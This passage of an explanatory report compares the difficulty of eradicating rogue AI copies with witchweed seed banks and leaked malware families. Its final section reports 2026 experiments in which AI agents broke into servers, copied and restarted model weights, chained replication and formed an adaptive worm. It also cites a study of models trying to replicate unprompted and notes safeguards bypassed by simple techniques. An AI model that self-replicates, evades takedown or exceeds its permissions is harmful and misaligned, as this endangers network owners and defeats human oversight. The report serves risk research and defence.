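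Some of those 2,530 acres may already be free of the weed. APHIS's *2024 Witchweed Regulated Area* (2024) classes about 1,182 acres as infested and 1,349 as released but still under survey to confirm that no live seed is left. Surveyors checked more than 38,000 acres in the 2024 financial year and found no new or reinfested land. The next year they checked more than 20,000 acres and found four that were new or reinfested.

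Weed scientists call it eradication when they clear a plant from one region. Under the Dahlem definitions, success in the Carolinas would count only as elimination, because witchweed is still widespread in Africa and Asia.

### Why plants keep seeds in reserve

Ecologists call the live, ungerminated seeds in the ground a soil seed bank. In 1966 the biologist Dan Cohen showed mathematically why an annual plant should leave some of its seeds dormant. Suppose each seed that sprouts leaves ten new seeds in a good year and none in a dry one. If all the seeds sprout every year, 100 seeds become 1,000 after a good year, but the first dry year wipes out the population. If only half sprout each year and the dormant ones survive, 100 seeds become 550 after a good year, and 275 remain if the next year is dry.

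Natural selection therefore favours some dormancy wherever the weather is unreliable. *Remarkable Longevity of Herbarium-Derived Seeds of the Rare and Threatened Annual Legume* describes seed banks as a buffer against periods when seedlings cannot establish themselves. Witchweed's main risk is the lack of a host. If a farmer grows no corn for five years, the seeds can stay dormant and germinate when the farmer plants corn again in the sixth.

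Some seeds last far longer than witchweed's. In 1879 the botanist William Beal buried 20 bottles of seeds at what is now Michigan State University, so that his successors could dig them up at intervals and see which seeds still grew. Most kinds stopped germinating within a few decades. But Telewski and Zeevaart (2002) reported in *The 120‐yr period for Dr. Beal's seed viability experiment* that half of the mullein seeds from one bottle germinated after 120 years.

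The team dug up the sixteenth bottle in April 2021. Twenty of its seeds sprouted, according to WKAR's *MSU research team working with 142-year-old seeds still seeing growth* (2021). Four bottles remain, and the experiment will end in 2100, according to MSUToday (2023). Dry storage can preserve seeds for even longer. *Assessing Extreme Seed Longevity* (Porteous, Nesbitt and colleagues, 2019) cites a date palm seed that germinated in 2005 at an estimated age of 2,000 years.

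### The arithmetic of the last few seeds

If the same fraction of a seed bank dies or germinates each year and no new seeds arrive, the number left after *t* years is

N(t) = N₀e^(−kt)

Here N₀ is the number of seeds at the start and *k* is the rate of loss. The half-life, the time it takes for half the seeds to disappear, is ln 2 ÷ *k*, or about 0.69 ÷ *k*.

Suppose a field contains one million seeds with a half-life of two years, so *k* is about 0.35 per year. The number of seeds falls by 90 per cent every 6.6 years. Getting from a million seeds to one takes six such steps, or about 40 years.

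Even then the field may not be clear, because one surviving seed is only the average. If the seeds die independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is alive after 40 years. That chance falls to 1 per cent after about 53 years.

The length of a campaign therefore depends much more on how long the seeds last than on how many there are. Removing 99 per cent of the million seeds on the first day would shorten the wait for the last one only from 40 years to 27. If the seeds had a half-life of 120 years, as the mullein result roughly suggests, a million of them would take about 2,400 years to dwindle to one.

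The formula is a simplification, because seeds in a real field last for different lengths of time at different depths. Smith, Birch and Vitelli (2025), in *Ding Dong the Witch Is (Nearly) Dead*, cite a burial experiment in which witchweed seeds survived for up to 14 years when buried 152 centimetres deep but less than nine at 30 centimetres. The shallow seeds disappear first, so the decline slows as deeper seeds make up more of the remainder.

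The official limit of 15 years may also be too low for a whole field. In the example, about 5,500 of the million seeds, or one in 180, would still be alive after 15 years. A trial with a few hundred buried seeds could easily miss survivors that rare. Tasker knew of parasitic weeds that had sprouted as soon as someone planted a host in a field that had lain fallow for 50 years.

### Making the seeds germinate

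Waiting 40 years is impractical, so the campaign makes the seeds germinate where they cannot survive. Workers inject the soil with ethylene, a gas that ripening fruit gives off. The gas makes witchweed seeds sprout as they would beside a root, and the seedlings die because they have no root to attach to. Weed scientists call this suicidal germination. The seeds respond only after a week or two in warm, moist soil.

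Cotton and soybean roots also make the seeds sprout, but the seedlings cannot feed on them. Corn works too, if someone destroys every witchweed plant before it sheds seed. APHIS gives the share of seeds that each method removes. The table's last column shows how many treatments would reduce a million seeds to one or fewer on average, if every treatment worked equally well and no new seeds arrived.

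| Method | Seeds removed per treatment | Treatments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bare fallow | 30% | 39 |
| Soybean | 55% | 18 |
| Corn | 70% | 12 |
| Tobacco | 80% | 9 |
| Cotton or ethylene | 90% | 6 |

One ethylene treatment a year could reduce the number of buried seeds as much in six years as bare fallow does in 39. An Australian trial gives some support to these rates. At these rates, 0.01 per cent of the seeds would survive four annual treatments with ethylene, and 4 per cent would survive four with soybean. Plant Health Australia reports that 0 and 3 per cent survived in the trial. The researchers found no live seeds in their samples after the ethylene treatments, but a whole field could still contain some.

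### How one plant can restart the clock

Killing old seeds achieves little if new ones keep arriving. Suppose the last seed in the example sprouts beside a corn plant after 40 years, and the witchweed sheds 50,000 seeds before anyone notices. With a half-life of two years and no treatment, those seeds would take another 31 years to dwindle to one.

Australia found witchweed on a sugar cane farm near Mackay, Queensland, in July 2013, and later on neighbouring properties. The quarantine covers about 124 hectares, a much smaller area than in the Carolinas. The weed is very hard to spot before it flowers, and it can set seed within two weeks of flowering. Surveyors walk the infested paddocks every 5 to 14 days, in lines two or three metres apart. They plant rows of corn among the soybeans as a trap, because witchweed becomes visible only when it grows on a host.

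Each paddock earns points for treatments and clean surveys, and needs 100 to leave quarantine. A single witchweed plant resets the paddock's score to zero. By March 2025, tests on buried canisters of seed showed a decline of 99.98 per cent, which would reduce a million seeds to 200. By then, 98 per cent of the quarantined land had been released.

But in January 2024 surveyors had found a dense patch of witchweed in a paddock next to a quarantined one. Nobody had seen the weed there before, so the soil was untreated, and the canisters had measured the decline only where the programme was already operating. Workers destroyed the plants before they set seed, but 14 more came up in the same paddock in February and March 2025.

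In June 2026 the governments and farm groups that fund the programme approved its last phase, four years of surveys to confirm that the weed has gone. The Australian Department of Agriculture's *National Management Group Communiqué* (2026) gives the end date as June 2030. That is little more than five years after the plants found in March 2025, whereas Smith and colleagues had planned ten years of surveys for each released paddock. Ten years of checks have proved useful in the United States, where surveyors found the weed again in two released fields, both next to land still under treatment, according to the Weed Science Society of America's *New Studies Lift the Veil on Witchweed’s Spooky Powers* (2015). Such relapses occurred at less than 1 per cent of released American sites, according to a 1992 review that Smith and colleagues cite.

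### Small infestations are easier to clear

In 2002 the ecologists Marcel Rejmánek and Michael Pitcairn compared attempts to eradicate 18 kinds of weed in California. Professionals usually succeeded where the weed covered less than one hectare. They cleared about a third of infestations between 1 and 100 hectares, and a quarter of those between 101 and 1,000. Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought eradication was very unlikely above 1,000 hectares with realistic resources. The Carolinas began with about 175 times that area, so clearing even 99 per cent of it was remarkable.

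The Australian weed scientist Dane Panetta and colleagues later gave as much weight to how long the seeds last, how easily searchers can spot the plants, and whether they have found the edges of the infestation. Kochia, which farmers had sown for fodder in Western Australia, covered more than 3,000 hectares in the early 1990s, yet the state eradicated it within about a decade. Its seeds seldom survive more than a year or two, and the authorities knew where farmers had planted it.

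The number of parties holding copies of a rogue AI probably affects how hard it is to eradicate, much as the infested area does for a weed. Altered weights on three servers would be like a patch smaller than a hectare, and a popular open-weight model would be like an infestation far larger than the witchweed in the Carolinas.

### Why stored weights may never run out

Disks fail, so a population of neglected files would also decline. With an invented half-life of five years, a million copies on abandoned drives would take about 100 years to dwindle to one. But people can copy a file to a new drive before the old one fails, whereas a buried seed must grow into a plant before it can multiply. If holders make new copies at a rate *c*, the exponent in the formula becomes (*c* − *k*)*t*, and the number of copies does not fall if *c* is at least *k*. A single archive that replaces its drives on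 time is enough to keep the number from reaching zero, though the old weights may become less useful.

Stored copies also have no known counterpart to ethylene, which makes witchweed seeds in the soil germinate automatically. A file on an unplugged drive does not respond to anything. Germination also uses up the seed, but running a model leaves its stored file intact. Even if investigators could trick every holder into running their copy, just as many dormant copies would remain afterwards unless investigators seized the drives.

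The small program in Gruetzemacher's scenario is a partial exception. It restarts a defeated agent when the news suggests that the authorities are relaxing. Investigators could publish false news and watch for the restart, much as the surveyors at Mackay plant corn and watch for witchweed. This would work only because part of the agent is still running.

The rule that carries over best is to stop active cases before they add to the reserve. At Mackay, that means finding each plant before it sheds seed, so surveyors can safely leave several days between visits. A rogue agent could add to its reserve much faster. At one gigabit per second, a 119-gigabyte model file like the one in Air and colleagues' experiments takes about 16 minutes to copy to another machine.

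## Zeus, Mirai and Babuk: malware families built from leaked source code

Malicious software, or malware, comes back because people want to use it, unlike witchweed seeds, which stay in the soil although nobody wants them there. Programmers write malware as source code, which is text that they can read and edit and that a tool translates into a working program. Criminals normally keep this text secret, but sometimes it leaks. Well-known examples are the leaks of Zeus in 2011, Mirai in 2016 and Babuk in 2021. Each time, strangers built new malware from the code, and arrests and police raids did little to stop them.

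### Zeus, 2011

Zeus was a trojan, a program disguised as something harmless. It stole the details people typed into their bank's website. Its author, who used the name Slavik, sold it to other criminals as a kit. The kit cost up to $10,000, according to HITB's *Source code leaked for pricey ZeuS crimeware kit* (2011).

Slavik seemed to retire in late 2010. KrebsOnSecurity's *SpyEye v. ZeuS Rivalry Ends in Quiet Merger* (2010) reported that he had given the source code to the developer of SpyEye, a competing trojan. By February 2011 somebody else appeared to be offering the code to the highest bidder, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2011). Virus Bulletin's *Zeus source code leaked* (2011) reported that the Danish security firm CSIS found the complete code on underground forums in May. Peter Kruse of CSIS knew of at least three places to download it and concluded that it was now permanently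 available.

Nobody has established who released the code or why. One theory was that the seller gave it away to create demand for paid extras, but a security executive quoted in Route Fifty's *Bank-robbing ZeuS Trojan returns* (2011) said none of the theories had hard evidence behind them.

New trojans based on the code appeared within months. One of them, Citadel, was one of the most popular banking trojans by 2013, according to MalwareTech's *Carberp source code, days away from full leak* (2013). CIO's *Leak of ZeusVM malware building tool might cause botnet surge* describes another, ZeusVM, whose building tool leaked in 2015. The leak let criminals make copies of ZeusVM even if they had never seen the original Zeus.

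Slavik had not retired. American prosecutors identify him as Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, and accuse him of running a private version called Gameover Zeus. Police in several countries took over its network in June 2014, but Bogachev has avoided arrest despite a $3 million reward. Microsoft and the FBI disrupted more than 1,400 Citadel networks in 2013, and in 2017 an American court sentenced one of Citadel's developers to five years in prison. Neither operation affected Zloader, a later trojan that also used Zeus code. Microsoft seized the web addresses used to control Zloader in April 2022, but by September 2023, more than twelve years after the Zeus code became public, Zloader's developers were working on a new version.

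### Mirai, 2016

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under one group's control. Three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, wrote Mirai and used it to take over routers, cameras and video recorders that still had their factory passwords. They then made the devices flood a website with junk traffic until it failed, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* recounts that Jha and White had a company that sold DDoS protection to people who ran Minecraft servers, and that the two attacked such servers themselves to win customers.

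In September 2016 Mirai knocked the website KrebsOnSecurity offline for nearly four days. About a week later, one of the attackers published the source code under the name Anna-senpai (KrebsOnSecurity, 2017). *Mirai DDoS Trojan behind KrebsOnSecurity attack; code made public by author* (Pascu, 2016) quotes the reasons given in the forum post, which were that the author had made enough money and that "there's lots of eyes looking at IOT now". "IOT" is the internet of things, meaning household devices with an internet connection. Publication may also have protected the authors, because having the code no longer marked anyone as its creator.

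Three weeks after the release, an unidentified attacker used the code to attack Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and Twitter, Netflix and Reddit went down. In November a version of Mirai cut off more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany.

The FBI soon identified Mirai's three authors, who pleaded guilty in December 2017. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*, their involvement in the original Mirai ended when Jha posted the code, and other criminals had used variants ever since. The three helped the FBI with later investigations and received probation. Around the time of the pleas, a new variant called Satori infected more than 260,000 routers.

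The largest descendants came much later. Aisuru appeared in 2024 and, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), uses the code that leaked in 2016. Kimwolf, an offshoot of Aisuru, infects Android devices such as smart televisions. The table shows how the attacks grew, in terabits (trillions of bits) of junk traffic per second. The 2016 figures come from Censys and the next four from KrebsOnSecurity. The last is a Cloudflare measurement cited in The Hacker News' *Global DDoS Attacks* (2026).

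| Date | Botnet | Peak traffic (terabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Mirai, run by its authors | 0.62 |
| October 2016 | Mirai, run by an unidentified attacker | About 1 |
| May 2025 | Aisuru | 6.35 |
| May 2025, days later | Aisuru | More than 11 |
| September 2025 | Aisuru | More than 22 |
| 6 October 2025 | Aisuru | 29.6 |
| November 2025 | Aisuru and Kimwolf | 31.4 |

The last attack was about 50 times as large as the first, but lasted only 35 seconds. Censys attributes the growth to a larger supply of vulnerable devices, not to cleverer malware. Faster home internet connections probably contributed too. But Aisuru's operators also kept looking for new flaws in devices, and reportedly broke into a router manufacturer's update server to infect its customers' routers.

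### What the 2026 takedown achieved

On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized servers and web addresses that controlled the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while police in Canada and Germany targeted the people behind them. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man in May on suspicion of running Kimwolf.

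One reason to attack all four at once was that rival groups can take over a dismantled botnet's devices, as they did when American authorities dismantled the Rapper Bot botnet in August 2025 and rivals divided up its devices. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout, told Krebs that even a cleaned device usually gets infected again within minutes of being plugged back in.

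The effects of the March operation did not last. Censys found that only 9 per cent of Aisuru's known control servers stayed active afterwards, but within four months the number of reported servers was more than double its level before the takedown. That count comes from a database anyone can contribute to, so part of the rise may only reflect more people looking. Nokia, which took part in the operation, reported that Kimwolf had split into more than 20 competing botnets. Over the same period, the number of devices used in DDoS attacks each day rose from roughly one million to eight or nine million.

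Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from such attacks, counts those above one terabit per second. Its figures for the first half of the year imply about 130 between January and March and 805 between April and June (Cloudflare, 2026). The number fell to 251 between July and September. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Reports 18.2 Million Network-Layer DDoS Attacks in Q3, Up 38%* (2026) calls the takedown the likely cause of the fall, but Cloudflare (2026) calls it only a possible cause.

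The timing gives reason for doubt. After the authorities acted in the last two weeks of the first quarter, the number of very large attacks rose sixfold. It then fell, but remained almost twice as high as in the first quarter. In August alone, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classed as Mirai, about a fifth of all the traffic it blocked at that level of the network during the quarter.

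### Babuk, 2021

Babuk was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. The group behind it became notorious in April 2021 for attacking the police department in Washington, DC. Two months later, the tool used to build the ransomware appeared online. The Record reported the leak in *Builder for Babuk Locker ransomware leaked online*, but could not establish whether it came from a failed sale, a rival or a security researcher.

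The full source code followed on 3 September. Security Affairs reported that the leaker was one of the developers, a 17-year-old in Russia with terminal lung cancer. The story is hard to check. It came from vx-underground, a group that collects malware for researchers and also offered the code for download. Some members of the original group had meanwhile started again as Babuk V2.

Other attackers were soon using Babuk, and Cisco Talos, a security research group, thought the leak might have encouraged them. In one campaign, the attackers demanded $10,000 from each victim. The leak also helped some victims, because it included several keys. The security company Avast used these to make a free tool that could recover only files encrypted with those keys.

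The code was particularly useful to criminals who wanted to attack large company servers but could not write the software themselves. By May 2023 the security company SentinelOne had found ten ransomware families that used Babuk code for this purpose. That month American prosecutors charged a Russian, Mikhail Matveev, with taking part in Babuk's attacks, but arresting him would not have stopped the ten families. Arrests did help against individual descendants. Dutch police caught the person behind the $10,000 campaign, and Talos used the key they recovered to help that attacker's victims.

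### Emotet came back without a leak

Emotet was a trojan that spread by email and gave other criminals access to the computers it infected. American investigators counted about 1.6 million infected computers. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over Emotet's servers and sent infected machines an update that deleted it on 25 April. For several months Emotet seemed to be gone.

In November 2021, machines infected with another trojan, TrickBot, began to download a new version of Emotet. Emotet's source code had never become public, and the new version closely resembled the old one, so people from the original group had very probably rebuilt the network. Police had arrested two suspects in Ukraine in January 2021 but had not caught everyone who had the code. The new Emotet was active, with long pauses, until 2023.

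In principle, police could have prevented Emotet's return by finding a handful of people and their computers. They could not have done the same with Mirai after its source code became public on 30 September 2016, because anyone might have had a copy. If only one criminal group held a rogue AI's altered weights, police could in principle find every copy, as with Emotet. If the weights had spread through public websites, investigators could hope to shut down individual networks but not to collect the copies, as with Mirai.

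### How analysts trace a family

Analysts usually have only the finished program, not its source code, so they look for long stretches of identical instructions, reused encryption keys, the same built-in list of passwords, and settings stored in the same way. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* describes how the researchers Ya Liu and Hui Wang sorted more than 21,000 Mirai samples into 116 branches.

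These family trees are less reliable than those for polioviruses, which mutate at a fairly steady rate. A programmer may leave malware unchanged for five years and then rewrite half of it in a week, so its age is hard to estimate from the number of changes in its code.

Malware families can also merge, as when SpyEye's developer set out to combine Zeus with his own trojan. Mirai may itself derive from an older botnet program, Bashlite. Softpedia's *Source Code of DDoS Botnet That Attacked Krebs Released by Its Author* (2016) cites a researcher who considered Mirai an improved version of it. Another program, BotenaGo, attacks devices in much the same way as Mirai but contains none of its code. SentinelOne found similarities between Babuk and the ransomware of two larger groups, Conti and REvil, and suggested that all three groups might have hired the same developer.

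Once source code is public, shared code no longer shows that the same people are at work, so analysts need other evidence. In 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked a new botnet to older ones through a server address in its code. Such a link suggests the same operators, but unrelated criminals sometimes rent the same servers. Names are even weaker evidence. When a channel using the name Babuk Locker began to advertise in early 2025, Allender and Sirokova (2025) had to investigate whether it was connected to the group that had closed in 2021.

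Investigators of rogue AI would face this problem too if they found the same open-weight model on two hacked servers. Thousands of unrelated people use such models, so the match would not show that an agent had copied itself from one server to the other.

### Motives and improvements

People's intentions matter more than anything else with malware, whereas they mattered little with the animal reservoirs and buried seeds. Most people who downloaded Mirai's code probably never attacked anyone, but a few saw a way to make money or cause trouble, and within three weeks one of them had disrupted much of the American internet.

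People also improve what they restart. Aisuru's operators added new ways into devices that did not exist when Mirai was written, whereas the influenza virus of 1977 was almost the same as its ancestors from around 1950. A stored rogue agent could likewise return with better tools or notes, and police who had studied only the old version might be unprepared.

Criminals might have less reason to restart a rogue AI than to reuse leaked malware. They want a botnet that follows their orders so they can rent it out, and a rogue agent is by definition outside anyone's control. The more likely danger is that someone restarts a capable agent for profit, mistakenly expecting to control it.

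Mirai's history is also weaker evidence for the importance of stored code than it first appears. Censys argues that a steady supply of badly secured devices has kept this kind of botnet going. In July 2026, more than 500,000 machines on the internet still ran Boa, a web server that its developers abandoned in 2005. If every copy of Mirai had vanished, criminals could have written something similar and infected many of the same devices. Old malware that still circulates on unpatched machines depends on the same neglect. Securing the computers on which rogue AI agents could run may therefore do more good than searching for stored copies.

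### How model weights differ from source code

Mirai's source code is small enough to send as an email attachment. A model like Kimi K3.1 Pro fills most of a large portable drive, so fewer people will keep a copy and a download is easier to notice. The difference matters less for smaller models, which fit on an ordinary laptop.

Hardware is a larger obstacle. Mirai can run on millions of cheap cameras whose owners never check them. A large model needs specialised processors, whose owners have a financial reason to notice when somebody else is using them.

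A programmer can read Mirai's source code, find the part that does a particular job and replace it, but nobody can read a model's weights in this way. People can retrain a model without understanding its weights, but they cannot be sure what else they have changed. Defenders cannot read the weights either. They could learn exactly how Babuk worked from its leaked source code, but a copy of a rogue agent's weights would not show them what the agent was going to do.

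Malware also depends on the people who run it. After police seize a botnet's control servers, the infected devices can do little until somebody sends them new commands. A rogue agent plans its own actions, so arresting the person who restarted it would not necessarily stop it.

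## Self-replication experiments of 2026: when software can restart stored weights

People put leaked malware back into use, but AI agents can install software, so an agent that is already running might find a dormant copy of a model and start it without a person's help. Three teams tested parts of this in 2026 on computers set up for the purpose. They told their agents to spread, so the results show what agents can do when asked.

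### What agents could do in 2025

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test whether a model can obtain resources, get hold of model weights, install copies on other computers, and keep access to those computers. They judged that the best models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves but were improving rapidly. According to AISI, the models were good at dealing with companies that rent out computers, but struggled to install copies on those computers and keep access to them. A model that passed every task separately might still fail to replicate itself from start to finish.

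A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested only the copying step that year. They gave an agent based on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B direct access to a second computer, so it did not have to break in. The agent made a working copy in 70 per cent of attempts, according to Air and colleagues.

### Breaking in and starting a copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested breaking in and copying together. In most runs, the agent and its target were in separate compartments of one server, which behaved like two computers. The target ran a website with one flaw that was deliberately easy to exploit. In a single instruction, the researchers told the agent to break into the target and set up a working copy of a model and its harness there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered test questions.

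The Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models cannot access theirs, which are on their developers' servers, so they installed the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Installing another model's weights may or may not count as an agent copying itself, but it is still a case of software starting a stored model.

The table shows how far the agents got in the runs in which they did not refuse.

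| Model in charge | Runs | Full control of the target | Weights on the target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

GPT-5.4 made a working copy in 12 of 36 runs, or 33 per cent, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did.

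Claude Opus 4.5 usually got the weights onto the target server but could make them run in only 6 of 32 cases. Opus 4.6, released three months later, succeeded in 29 of 35. The Claude models hardly ever had trouble breaking into these easy targets. Opus 4.6 improved most on Opus 4.5 in getting a large model working on an unfamiliar server, which restarting a dormant copy also requires.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B mostly failed at an earlier stage. It was supposed to hand the installation to a second agent, but the second agent started in only half of the 30 runs in which the first agent had full control. The model also refused the task in 77 of 124 attempts. Counting these refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 19 per cent to 7 per cent. As with other open-weight models, retraining could remove the refusals.

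A working copy could also attack the next computer. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 per cent of runs against a second target and 6 per cent against a third, each of which had a different security flaw. In a separate test, Air and colleagues rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first. It broke into the second computer and started a copy there. That copy did the same to the third, and the copy on the third did the same to the fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until the researchers ended the experiment.

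At a success rate of one in three, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts. If each agent had only one target and one try, most chains of replication would soon end.

### Why a group of agents outlasts its failures

Agents that can retry do much better. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-driven computer worm, a program that spreads between machines by copying itself. The team, led from the University of Toronto, used an unaltered 2025 open-weight model that fits on one specialised processor. They released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, and left it alone for seven days each time.

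On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70 per cent) and replicated to 20.4 (62 per cent). The paper gives the share under full control as 73.8 per cent, which does not match its own count. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations.

A full attack succeeded about 37 per cent of the time, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research. If each attempt independently had that chance, at least one would succeed 60 per cent of the time in two attempts and 75 per cent of the time in three. Real attempts are not independent, since some machines are harder to break into than others, but the calculation shows how an agent whose attacks usually fail can still take over most of a network in a week.

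The agents also shared the passwords they found and reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine. An agent could break into a machine again after somebody had cleaned it. Many devices lacked a processor that could run the model, so the agents on them sent their questions to a copy on a machine that had one. If that machine failed, the agents sent their questions to another.

A "copy" of this worm on a smart device therefore contained the scaffolding but no weights. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop the worm. But by their description, disabling every machine that ran the model would leave the other agents unable to plan. A company cleaning its network would do well to start with those machines.

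The test favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, and none had active defences. At first the agents also relied on a model running outside the network, on machines that the scenario treats as already infected. However, the researchers left out features that would have hidden the worm or made it harder to remove. The worm also read published security notices and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only in 2026, after the model was trained. A stored model may therefore be less outdated as an attacker than its training date suggests.

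### Television boxes and smart ovens

Both of these experiments needed specialised processors. On 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic released *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, in which they asked whether cheap household devices would be enough.

Researchers split a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion weights across 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) per second, or about 34,000 tokens a day, which is very roughly 25,000 English words. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so the experiment shows that stored weights can run on such hardware, but not that software can start them there.

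Each box held a different part of the model, so unplugging one would presumably stop the whole group unless another box had a copy of its part. If each box were switched on 95 per cent of the time, all 15 would be on together less than half the time.

A second experiment tested whether an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion weights, could get another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, running on nine types of hardware. The agent succeeded on eight. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, describes how agents left notes about their mistakes for their successors. The success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to between 61 and 84 per cent in later ones, although the weights stayed the same. An investigator who deleted the weights but missed the notes would leave behind the information that made the next restart easier.

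In the third experiment, Zhou and Freeman put a worm on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large model from Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Breaking in took almost no skill, because the researchers had left open an entry point that required no login. They call the result an upper bound on what would happen with real devices.

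GLM-5.2 was too big to run on the imitation devices. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) explains that the model ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B on each device. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, even with all eight copies still running. The researchers write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026).

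Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that models with 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. By early December, nobody appeared to have published a result confirming this. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to qualify, had completed the full cycle at Palisade in May, but on servers with specialised processors, where starting a model is much easier than on a television box.

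Models that fit on a single cheap device are still unreliable. Saxton ran a model with a billion weights on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices to control. The model issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

Even a very large network of household devices would have little computing power. The Kimwolf botnet infected about two million devices at its peak, enough for some 133,000 groups of 15. The researchers estimate that such a network could do the work of about 40 H100 processors, according to 华尔街见闻. At the cloud prices that Air and colleagues paid, a customer could rent them for $100 to $160 an hour. A rogue agent would gain little speed from these devices, but it would no longer depend on a cloud company that could close its account.

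### Public model libraries as a supply

Zhou and Freeman mention that an AI worm could carry its weights with it or download them again from a public library. Air and colleagues had already seen agents do both. In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the first computer to the second. In some, it worked out that the same model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it instead. Nobody had suggested this to the agents, and it happened most often with Claude Opus 4.6.

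A rogue agent that runs on an unmodified public model needs to store only its program, its instructions and the model's name, which take up almost no space, because it can download the weights again. Even if investigators deleted the weights from every infected computer and seized every private backup, an agent still running elsewhere could download the same file that afternoon. Model libraries would keep offering the file because millions of people download models from them for ordinary reasons.

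Only people can bring a file on an unplugged drive back into use, but any running agent with internet access and a suitable computer can reach a file in a public library. As long as such an agent exists, the library is a source of new cases, like the infected dogs in Chad.

Relying on a library would also make the agent vulnerable. The library's staff could remove the model or block suspicious downloads, which would at least delay agents that had no weights of their own. But the staff would probably hesitate to cut off thousands of legitimate users, and copies of popular models exist under other names and on other sites. Libraries are less useful to an agent with stolen or altered weights, because somebody would first have to upload them.

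### The experts' objections

Outside experts think the experiments made replication look easier than it is. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that Palisade's agents had carried out a series of fairly standard break-in tasks. The article, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, also notes that the researchers had made the targets vulnerable on purpose. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized Anthropic's study more harshly, writing that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Nolan reports that Kurtzer objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the researchers had told the agents to spread, and that the targets had no login.

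Air and colleagues concede much of this about their own tests. Real servers have firewalls and monitoring, and their websites rarely expose the login details that the agents used. The agents also knew the address of each target. The researchers reply that models are getting better at breaking in, and that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in.

Later evidence supports the first part of that reply. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, can build complete, working attacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also rated GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities highly. Still,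 nobody has publicly combined attacks of that quality with self-replication against defended computers, so this evidence only partly answers the objection to the planted flaws.

A second objection is that network traffic could reveal the copying. Sending 119 gigabytes across a monitored office network would probably attract attention. Even a small model takes up several gigabytes, and an internet provider could notice a television box that kept sending files of that size. But such transfers are routine in a data centre. The agents at Palisade also used several transfer methods, so defenders could not look for just one.

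Defenders may also be too slow. Each replication at Palisade took 30 to 60 minutes. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. An agent that needed an hour per copy could make 240 copies in ten days, one after another, if it could find 240 suitable machines.

Finding suitable machines is the harder problem, since so few servers have the right processors. Watkins considers it infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself. Smaller models partly avoid the hardware problem because they need less equipment, but they make more mistakes. Zhou and Freeman expect a worm on household devices to take days to double in number. If setting up one copy took 50,000 tokens (an invented figure), an agent writing 0.39 tokens per second would need about a day and a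 half.

People told the agents to replicate. This matters less for restarts, because a criminal could give the same instruction, and more for whether an agent would replicate on its own initiative. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under operational pressure and with access to a server cluster, but AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

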